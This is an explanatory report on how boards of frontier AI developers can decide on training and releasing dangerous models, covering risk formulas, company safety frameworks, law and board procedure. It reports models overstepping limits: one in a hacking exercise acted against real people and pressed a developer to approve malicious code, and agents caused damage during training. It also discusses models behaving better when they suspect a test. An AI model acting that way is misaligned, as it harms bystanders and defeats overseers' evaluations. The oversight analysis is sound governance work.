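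The simple rule of investing whenever benefits exceed costs ignores the value of waiting. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel found that, under reasonable assumptions, it can be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs. Their simulations concern benefits and costs that drift over time, so a board should not apply the same ratio to a dangerous model. The reasoning still applies, because a company can usually release a model it has held back but may be unable to undo the damage from releasing it.

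The value of waiting is the gain to the company or society from delaying a choice until more is known, minus the cost of the delay. In the invented case, society's best choice without the test is to abandon the model, which is worth 0, so waiting for the test is worth 7.8 to society. The company's best choice without the test is to release the model, which is worth 3 to the company, so waiting is worth −0.2. If the test took four weeks and the costs of delay built up evenly, the company would wait up to about three weeks for the result and society almost twenty.

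A test result is worth waiting for only if it might change the decision. Suppose the test also flagged 30 per cent of safe systems. About 2.6 per cent of the flagged systems would then be dangerous. That is below the company's break-even probability of 4 per cent, so the company would release the system despite the warning and would have no reason to pay for the test. Society's break-even probability is 0.4 per cent, so society would want the company to heed the warning. The company's executives could truthfully tell the board that most systems that fail the test are safe.

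Waiting is often most valuable before a large training run, when the company can still avoid both the cost of the run and the danger. Once the run is finished, that money has been spent and should not affect the decision.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The formulas so far treat each extra billion dollars as equally valuable. That is reasonable for counting a company's profit, but it works poorly for judging a technology that might make everybody several times richer or kill them all. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models society's choice about such a technology.

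In the simpler version, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g each year, and each year of use carries a probability δ (delta) of human extinction. Society should keep using AI for another year if δ × v is less than g, where v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 and a year's consumption at about $40,000, so v is about 6.

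Let g be 10 per cent. If the yearly risk is 1 per cent, another year costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and brings a gain of 10 per cent, so society should continue. If the risk is 2 per cent, the cost is 12 per cent and society should stop at once. Jones calls these two risks "completely made up", but experts could easily disagree by that much.

How long society should continue at the 1 per cent risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. As people get richer, v rises, because staying alive matters more compared with buying more. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. This case has a risk-aversion coefficient of 1. With a coefficient of 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4 per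 cent chance of extinction.

In a second version, society takes the risk once, at the start. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| Aversion to risk | 10% yearly growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% yearly growth, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For more risk-averse people, even unlimited wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because society is then risking lives to lengthen lives. A developer that wants to continue a system should therefore base its argument more on cures for disease than on economic growth, and expect directors to question its claims about cures closely.

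These limits are too generous if society can get the same benefits later at less risk. Jones leaves that possibility out of his model but says it may be best to delay AI until the risk can be lowered. *'The AI Dilemma'*, an online extension of the model, adds the option to pause, and in its corrected code, pausing is sometimes the best choice. The limits also cannot be applied to one company's AI system, because it would bring only a small part of the growth or the cures.

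### When nobody knows the probability

One objection to all these formulas is that nobody knows p. In the invented case, lowering p from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent would turn society's expected loss of 30 into a gain of 5, and no existing test can reliably distinguish between those probabilities. Weil replies, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, that every programme to reduce AI risk relies on some estimate, at least implicitly. This is right, and it also applies to a board that continues without writing a number down, but it doesn't tell the board which estimate to use.

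A board can work with a range for p instead of a precise estimate. In the example, testing first is better for society than releasing the model untested if p is above about 0.05 per cent, and better than abandoning it if p is below about 1.8 per cent. A board confident that p lies between those figures would know that testing is the best of the three options for society.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much society should spend on making AI safer. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth about $100,000 to an American, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones ran 10 million simulations, varying the risk of extinction from 0 to 2 per cent and using wide ranges for how well the spending would work. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1 per cent of national output a year, without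 counting future generations. In a third of the simulations, however, the best amount was nothing, because the risk was low or the spending did little to reduce it.

A range is therefore most useful when the same choice is best across nearly all of it. When it isn't, the board has to decide how much weight to give each end, and uncertainty doesn't justify using the lower one. If p is equally likely to be 0.1 per cent or 3 per cent, its average is 1.55 per cent and the expected harm is 77.5, nearly all of it from the higher figure.

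The board could instead fix a limit in advance and stop whenever the estimated risk exceeds it, whatever the expected profit. Executives who want a release can always find a larger estimate of its benefits, but under a fixed limit that would not change the decision. The board would still have to estimate p, although a company can partly avoid this by tying the limit to abilities it can test, as published safety frameworks do. A limit is also crude because it ignores benefits. If set at 0.4 per cent, it would allow a trivial model worth 2 to society with an expected harm of 15, and forbid one worth 200 with an expected harm of 50. Ten models that each just met the limit would together carry a risk of almost 4 per cent, so the board would also need a limit on the total.

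Others would refuse to trade some harms at all. They might say that no benefit to customers could justify a serious risk of killing millions of people who never agreed to it and could not be compensated. Jones's model shows why this view is attractive. At the lowest level of risk aversion, the model implies that unlimited consumption is worth any chance of extinction short of certainty, a result Jones finds unappealing. In the model, a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people feel otherwise, which could justify stricter limits.

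An absolute refusal cannot apply to every risk above zero, because almost any powerful system has some tiny chance of contributing to a disaster. Stopping the system could also contribute to one, if the system would have found a dangerous flaw in a hospital's software or helped to contain an epidemic. The board therefore has to decide which probabilities are serious enough to count, which means setting a fixed limit, probably a very low one. That limit does not rise when the benefits grow. If the social gain in the invented case doubled to 40, a board that balanced costs and benefits would accept twice the risk, up to 0.8 per cent, while a board with a fixed limit would accept no more than before.

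## Safety frameworks that settle part of the decision in advance

A board can adopt a safety framework to set a fixed limit before anyone knows how much a particular model would earn. The idea came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework.

### From a named danger to a decision

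OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a fairly typical example. It tracks three kinds of AI ability that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage: biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research.

OpenAI sets two capability thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can run the whole process of making a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human help.

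OpenAI next runs automated tests on biological weapons, which cover five stages from the first idea to the weapon's release and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. It tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, because an attacker might find a way around the refusals. If the score passes a level that OpenAI chose beforehand, experts may examine the model in more depth. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

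A model that crosses the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, such as monitoring of users or access only for vetted customers. One that crosses the Critical threshold also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of staff, assesses the safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may do so without the group.

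Most of the discretion lies in judging whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, as the framework requires. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This is a good objection, because one executive could accept a filter that stops 90 per cent of attacks, another could insist on 99.9 per cent, and both could claim to be following the framework.

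### How the frameworks differ

The largest developers disagree about whether a dangerous ability should halt a model's training or only its release. The table compares OpenAI's framework with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | What triggers a hold | What the hold covers | Who decides | Role of the board |
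|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model crosses a threshold and lacks adequate safeguards | Release at High; development as well at Critical | Chief executive or a delegate | May reverse the decision |
| Anthropic | A model can automate AI research, and Anthropic either clearly leads or is less safe than rivals that have contained the risk | Development and release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Must approve if comparison with rivals is a major part of the case; otherwise learns of the decision afterwards |
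| Google | A model reaches a dangerous ability and the remaining risk is unacceptable, or its security is inadequate | Release and some internal use; development only if security is inadequate | An "appropriate governance function" | Not specified |

Google can therefore keep training a model that has become dangerous, as long as it protects the model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) from theft and tampering. This makes sense if the main danger is a criminal who gets hold of the finished model, but less sense after the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents did damage during training and testing.

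*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI staff member, points out that Google does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. A director of Alphabet, Google's parent company, could not tell from the framework whether any release needs the board's approval.

Anthropic's text is clearer and specifies when its directors must vote, which GovAI and Sharma described differently. If Anthropic relies even partly on the argument that rivals' models already create most of the risk, its report must include an analysis of those rivals. But the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report only if the argument "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Someone must judge whether the role is major, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who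 make the decision by themselves when that approval isn't required.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, published in April 2026, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as more rigorous than the framework it replaced. Under that earlier framework, Meta had promised to stop developing a model that reached its critical level and not to release one that reached its high level.

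All three companies in the table let rivals' behaviour affect the decision. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then publicly admit the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind has a looser rule that lets it consider, when assessing a release, whether similar models with weak safeguards are already available, because its own model would then add little risk.

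Companies with these frameworks still have to weigh risks against benefits. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report explaining whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. A director who thinks a model will cure diseases could argue for accepting more risk.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was much stricter. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic publicly promised not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. GovAI explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of ability.

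Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay only for models it calls "highly capable". A model would qualify if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. It would also qualify if AI appeared to have doubled the pace of AI progress and progress was likely to speed up further. If AI training normally became nine times more effective in a year, it would become 81 times more effective in a year at the doubled pace.

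Anthropic must then delay such a model in two situations:

- It has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

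A company in a close race with one careless rival is in neither situation, and this may well be the most likely case. The conditions also leave out some very dangerous models. For example, a model that could do the work of the few specialists able to design a new biological weapon would not count as highly capable unless it could also automate AI research. Anthropic promises to keep strong protections on such a model, but does not promise to delay it if those protections prove inadequate. In April 2026, the company added that it remained free to pause in other cases, and the policy now calls for it to "strongly consider" doing so.

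Anthropic's policy now favours continuing when the facts are uncertain. Under the old policy, when Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards as a precaution. Under the new one, it has no duty to delay if it cannot tell how far ahead of its rivals it is. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions for delay apply and will have to use its best judgment.

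Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. One company might also be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which considers security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

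Anthropic's argument for giving up its promise to pause rests mainly on the worry that a pause would leave the lead to careless rivals, and that it could then no longer do safety research on the best models. The ambiguity and the lack of government help are real, but they do not explain the decision, because a company can always stop, even if it cannot build the safeguards that would let it start again.

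Another argument for a looser rule is that a strict one tempts staff to understate what a model can do. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic had to decide whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It concluded that the model had not, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). People making such a judgment know that finding the threshold crossed will mean more work for their colleagues and perhaps a halt. This incentive is a reason to worry about a strict rule, but it isn't evidence that anyone understated the model's abilities.

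Critics replied that Anthropic had replaced an unconditional promise with a conditional one, and that it could have included the condition from the start if it had always intended one. Anthropic's new policy supports this criticism, because in it the company acknowledges that the old commitment applied regardless of what other developers did. The change also leaves staff who want to avoid a delay with a temptation to misstate what models can do. They can now overstate the abilities of a rival's model instead of understating those of their own, and a rival's unreleased models are much harder to check.

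### How researchers scored the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that whole process. The researchers published the passage and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores.

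Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so methods already in use could have closed much of the shortfall. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest in governance, where the scores were 20 and 75 per cent.

The companies' rules for stopping were weak. The researchers think a framework should commit the company to pause whenever it cannot put the required safeguards in place. Most companies instead wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would do so "as appropriate", and it was often unclear who had the final say or a veto. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero, although Anthropic scored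 75 per cent.

These figures measure only what companies have written down, so a careful company with sparse documents could score worse than a careless one with thorough documents. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were, and that scoring involved subjective judgment. Their standard comes from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote this study, and other experts might weight the criteria differently. The study appeared in December 2025, so Anthropic ranked first based on the policy that still contained the promise to pause.

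### What the law requires a framework to contain

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they set and test thresholds for catastrophic abilities, what safeguards they apply, and how they use outside assessors, protect model weights and respond to incidents. They must also explain how they review all this when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A developer that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

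The developer still chooses its own thresholds. SB 53 requires internal governance practices to ensure the company follows its framework, but it does not require the directors to approve the framework, nor does it make any one director responsible for it. The state can fine a company for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

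The European Union's Code of Practice is more demanding. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories commit to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its risks acceptable, so the Code covers training as well as release. METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the Code, with separate steps for identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable.

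The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk at the top of the company. Oversight goes to the board in its supervisory role, for instance through a risk or audit committee, or to another suitable independent body. Executives must be responsible for managing the risks, and a senior person who does not run the business activities that create those risks must support and monitor that work.

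OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns the oversight role to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in the EU. Those directors might refuse to offer a model in Europe, but they have no obvious authority over the American company's training runs.

OpenAI wrote that document to satisfy California and the EU, and keeps it separate from the *Preparedness Framework*. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. The separation matters because SB 53's fines apply to the framework a company publishes under the law. OpenAI defines the highest level of cyber ability almost identically in both documents, but only the *Preparedness Framework* contains the instruction to "halt further development". California would therefore find it harder to fine OpenAI for ignoring that instruction than for breaking a promise in the legal document. The instruction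 could still matter in court if OpenAI misled customers or investors about following it.

### Whether a company can bind itself

The companies can change these rules. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. The Trust must approve the choice of outside reviewers, but not changes to the rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation on each proposed change and the chief executive decides, although the board can reverse the decision.

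Anthropic issued nine versions of its safety policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Several changes made the rules easier to meet soon after the company had found them difficult. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the deadline to six months. It also disclosed that some tests had not been designed to establish a required safety margin, and it replaced the margin with a more general rule. In May 2025, the month it first applied its stricter security standard, it dropped the requirement that the standard prevent theft by sophisticated insiders.

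Some of these changes may have been improvements. Anthropic argued that rushing tests made them worse, and that the biological threat it had in mind came from large numbers of users, not from the few employees able to steal a model. Other revisions tightened the rules, such as an April 2026 change that let the Trust demand an outside review. But a director reading the history could not be confident that an inconvenient rule would still be in place when the company needed it.

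OpenAI can end a hold without changing its framework. The instruction to halt at the Critical level applies only until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI sets that standard. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026, it thought Astra might have reached it, but still said it would update the framework in the future. Within weeks, OpenAI had placed Astra at the Critical level and judged the model's safeguards good enough for release.

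A rule may still change what a company does even if the company can amend it. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons, because the policy made them a condition of launching new models. If Anthropic amends the policy, it must publish the new version and list the differences, and employees, journalists and regulators can ask why it made the change. This pressure is probably enough to hold a company to its rule when the safeguard is affordable and the delay would last weeks. It is much weaker when obeying the rule could lose the company its place in the market. Anthropic met its stricter 2025 standard at what it called reasonable cost, and rewrote the policy before it reached the levels that might have been impossible to meet.

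A board that wanted a firmer commitment could put the limit in the company's charter, which a Delaware board cannot change without a stockholder vote. It could also give an outside body a veto over changes. Either step could leave the company stuck with a bad rule. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and adapt, but the company later concluded that abilities at that level did not justify those safeguards.

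A better arrangement would let the board tighten a rule at once but make it wait to loosen one. Anthropic is currently allowed to publish a change on the day it takes effect, so it could relax a threshold and, that same day, release a model that had just crossed it. If a looser rule took effect only after three months, or applied only to models the company had not yet trained, executives would gain much less by changing the rule to release a particular model.

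## What reaches the board, and how the vote is prepared and recorded

A board can enforce a limit only if it learns that a model may have crossed that limit. Outside directors work part-time and don't test models themselves, so what they know about a model depends on who reports to them, what those people leave out and when the report arrives.

### One finding on its way to a vote

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model pressed a real developer to approve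 malicious code.

The institute published its result, but suppose a developer's own staff had found the same thing in private, three weeks before a planned release. The table shows how the finding might change on its way to the directors, even if nobody wrote anything false.

| Who passes it on | What they might write |
|---|---|
| Evaluators | Unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs with safeguards off; cause unknown; two testers want to delay the release |
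| Internal safety group | Unauthorised actions in about a fifth of test runs; safeguards should reduce this |
| Executives | Some unauthorised actions in testing; fixes on schedule |
| Board committee | One open safety issue, which management is handling |
| Papers for the full board | Safety review finished, with one item open |

Even the evaluators' version is uncertain. With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. The evaluators may also have missed some of what the model can do. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step, although it thought the risk of seriously understating the model's abilities was low. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that the people who test a model are often the people who built it. They want to release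 it, and may play down a worrying result without meaning to.

The safety group has to turn many results into one judgment, and disagreements can disappear in the process. Anthropic's policy provides some protection by sending staff comments on a draft risk report, along with the draft, to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, and later to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. An objection can therefore reach the directors even if the final report doesn't address it.

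Executives usually decide when the directors hear about a finding. Under Anthropic's normal procedure, the board receives a risk report after the two executives have approved it. At most companies the chief executive helps set the agenda, so an awkward item can come last in a long meeting or wait for the next one. In *AI in the Boardroom*, a law firm's guide, Bafus, Bell and Grasso (2026) note that directors depend almost entirely on management for the information they use. In 2023, OpenAI's directors complained about what their chief executive had told them.

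A rushed search for incidents can leave directors with incomplete evidence. When Anthropic searched its past transcripts for break-ins by its models, it used an AI agent, partly because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff found them in August while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Directors who had voted at the start of August would have relied on a count that left out the fourth incident.

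Courts also consider how hastily a board acted. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court held that the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, had been grossly negligent in approving its sale at a two-hour meeting. They had not studied the merger agreement and had relied on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive, who had arranged the deal.

A committee has more time for detail than the full board, but it must report what matters to the board, which SolarWinds' committees failed to do before the company was hacked. The length of the documents makes this hard. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), the summary of findings takes up about four pages, and the section on misalignment, the danger that a model will act against its developers' intentions, takes up more than 65. A director who read only the summary would miss the discussion on page 68 of the possibility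 that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### Models that suspect a test

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Directors could then read a reassuring report about a model that breaks the rules once customers use it.

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of its evaluations. It always behaves well when it does, and breaks the rules in 2 per cent of other cases. In 1,000 tests, there would be only about 40 in which it suspected nothing, and a 45 per cent chance that it broke the rules in none of them. The board would then read that the model had passed 1,000 tests. The example is extreme, because a model can suspect a test and misbehave anyway, but it shows why a large number of clean results may be weak evidence of how a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

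Test awareness also makes it hard to tell whether one model is safer than another. When the institute replayed its July scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but their outputs more often described it as a test. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or greater awareness explains the improvement. Directors can expect the better behaviour to continue after release if training explains it, but not if awareness does.

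Bad results are harder to dismiss. The institute's "Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident" (October 2026) found that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. This weakens any argument from executives that a model attacked only because it thought the target was simulated.

Directors can vote without settling the scientific dispute. They can ask for separate results for runs in which the model mentioned a test and runs in which it did not. They can also ask what the company has found by monitoring ordinary internal use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Neither answer would be conclusive, because a model may suspect a test without writing that it does.

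### Reports that bypass the executives

An internal audit team could give the board a second account of the finding. Such a team checks how well a company manages its risks and reports to the directors instead of senior management. In Schuett's description, the chief risk officer tells the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit tells it how much to trust that estimate. The auditors could interview the two testers who wanted a delay, compare the evaluators' report with the board's papers, and find out what happened to the objection, without needing to repeat the 43 runs.

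Schuett found no public sign that frontier developers had an internal audit team. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one, but accountants who mostly check financial controls would not know whether a test of an AI model was sound. Schuett also warns that internal audit slows work down and that senior managers can capture it. A board can make capture harder by choosing the team's leader and setting that person's pay itself.

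Anthropic also lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy, anonymously if they wish. Its board receives a quarterly update on these reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. If a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one director must be able to receive it.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous way to report concerns. The employee must believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. The company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses.

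The two schemes leave different gaps. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The two testers would probably qualify, but a salesperson who learned that the company was hiding their result probably would not. Anthropic's scheme is open to all its staff but covers only breaches of the company's policy, so it might not cover a danger that broke no rule. Both schemes could also be too slow. If the testers reported their concern just after a quarterly update, the company could release the model more than two months before the next update. Anthropic's rule on prompt notice applies only after the company has investigated the report and agreed that it is correct.

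### Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Outside reviewers can tell directors whether the company's own analysis supports its conclusions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic has also let METR examine its risk reports. Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim.

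A reviewer's reasons can matter more to a board than the verdict. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models' abilities were limited, and the safeguards and alignment training counted for much less, so a director cannot assume the same of the next, more capable model. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and examples missing from its public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

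For that review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing.

Embedded evaluators get much more access, since they work inside the company, follow training as it happens and can talk to employees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the chronology supports its argument. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has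 six members and that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions.

METR published the first results of its closer access in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Directors told only that METR agreed with the company would miss the disagreement most relevant to their next decision.

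Anthropic could not block that conclusion, but it could withhold evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. The public therefore cannot check METR's reasoning, but the directors may still be able to. Delaware law lets directors inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their role, and the board could ask METR to present the redacted material in person.

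The board also needs outside reviewers' comments before it votes. When Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review, reviewers receive the risk report within a week of when the directors do and have 30 days to comment. If the decision also needs the board's approval, the directors could vote before the comments arrive. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the vote. If a review isn't finished, the directors can refuse to vote until it is.

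Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the evaluator METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. The criticism of its authority is correct, but it matters less to a board than to the public, because directors can already stop a release and an evaluator can help them without a veto. The social ties are a more serious problem for directors, since an evaluator might soften bad news about friends.

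The company's power to end the arrangement is also a problem. One remedy would be to let only the board or the Trust dismiss an evaluator, and to have the evaluator report to directors without executives present. Each company would have to write its own rules for this. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years.

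### Holding the vote

Because a motion needs a majority of the directors present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. If nine directors attend, and four vote for a release, two vote against and three abstain, the motion fails.

A board can also act without meeting, but only if every director consents in writing or electronically. This works well for routine matters but is a poor way to approve a dangerous model, because nobody has to answer questions. If any director declines to consent, the others must hold a meeting to get a decision.

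A director with a conflict of interest, such as a large investment in a rival, should disclose it and normally leave before the discussion. The meeting can then lose its quorum. If five of nine directors attend and one leaves, the four who remain may be unable to decide.

Directors who do not understand a test can hire their own adviser. Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts as well as on the company's officers. They must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care. Directors could therefore rely on a cybersecurity specialist's report about whether a model can break into a browser, but probably not on that specialist's view of whether it would try to deceive its users. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's Supreme Court added that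 an expert's advice does not protect directors who overlooked an issue so obvious that missing it was grossly negligent.

Directors can approve a release subject to conditions, but these are useful only if somebody can check them. A condition such as "Management will continue to reduce unauthorised actions" would permit almost anything. The board could instead require 300 new runs with the release safeguards on and no unauthorised action in any of them. If the runs were independent and resembled real use, the board could then be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was below 1 per cent. With only 43 clean runs, it could be equally confident only that the rate was below about 7 per cent. The resolution should also name the person who will confirm the result, preferably somebody outside the team that built the model.

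A board can let its approval lapse after a set period, such as 60 days, unless the directors renew it. Executives who want to continue then have to return with new evidence. If the directors only promise to look again in 60 days, the release continues when they are busy or cannot agree. An expiry date suits an internal use or a release to selected customers, but it is of little use once a model's weights are published, because the company cannot take them back.

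A director who loses the vote should ask the secretary to record the objection and the reason for it. Delaware's statute expressly allows directors to avoid liability for unlawful dividends and share purchases by having their dissent recorded. In other cases, a recorded dissent is evidence of what the director knew and did. It also shows that the majority heard the warning, so they should record why they rejected it.

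### What Boeing's records showed

*In re Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, shows how much can depend on a board's records. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. Stockholders used their right to inspect the company's records to obtain about 44,000 documents, totaling more than 630,000 pages, and then filed a complaint accusing the directors of breaching their oversight duty.

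Before the first crash, no board committee was specifically responsible for aircraft safety. The audit committee dealt with risk in general, but not with aircraft safety. Safety was not a regular item on the board's agenda, and management raised it only when it saw fit. Employees had no established way to report safety concerns to the directors.

The chief executive took a week to write to the directors about the first crash. They first met to discuss it on November 23, nearly four weeks after it happened, in an optional telephone call, and treated it largely as a public relations problem. In February they decided to delay any investigation of their own until regulators had completed theirs. They created a committee to examine safety only after the second crash.

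The judge, Morgan Zurn, let the stockholders' claim proceed on both possible grounds: that the directors had set up no system for monitoring safety, and that they had ignored the warning from the first crash. Boeing pointed out that managers had sometimes discussed safety with the board and that federal regulators had reviewed the aircraft. Zurn held that occasional reports at management's discretion did not amount to a board-level system, and that satisfying a regulator did not prove the directors had done their own job. Because Boeing had produced so many documents, the court could infer that a discussion missing from them had not happened.

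Public statements also hurt the directors' case. Boeing's lead director had told reporters that the board acted promptly, but the records did not support this. The court thought his statements suggested that the directors knew what they should have been doing. The ruling decided only whether the suit could continue, and did not find the directors liable. The parties settled later that year for $237.5 million, which insurers paid.

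A frontier developer with an excellent safety team could still repeat Boeing's mistake if its directors discussed revenue at every meeting but safety only when the chief executive brought it up. The team's work would not prove that the board had supervised it.

### Writing minutes that others may read

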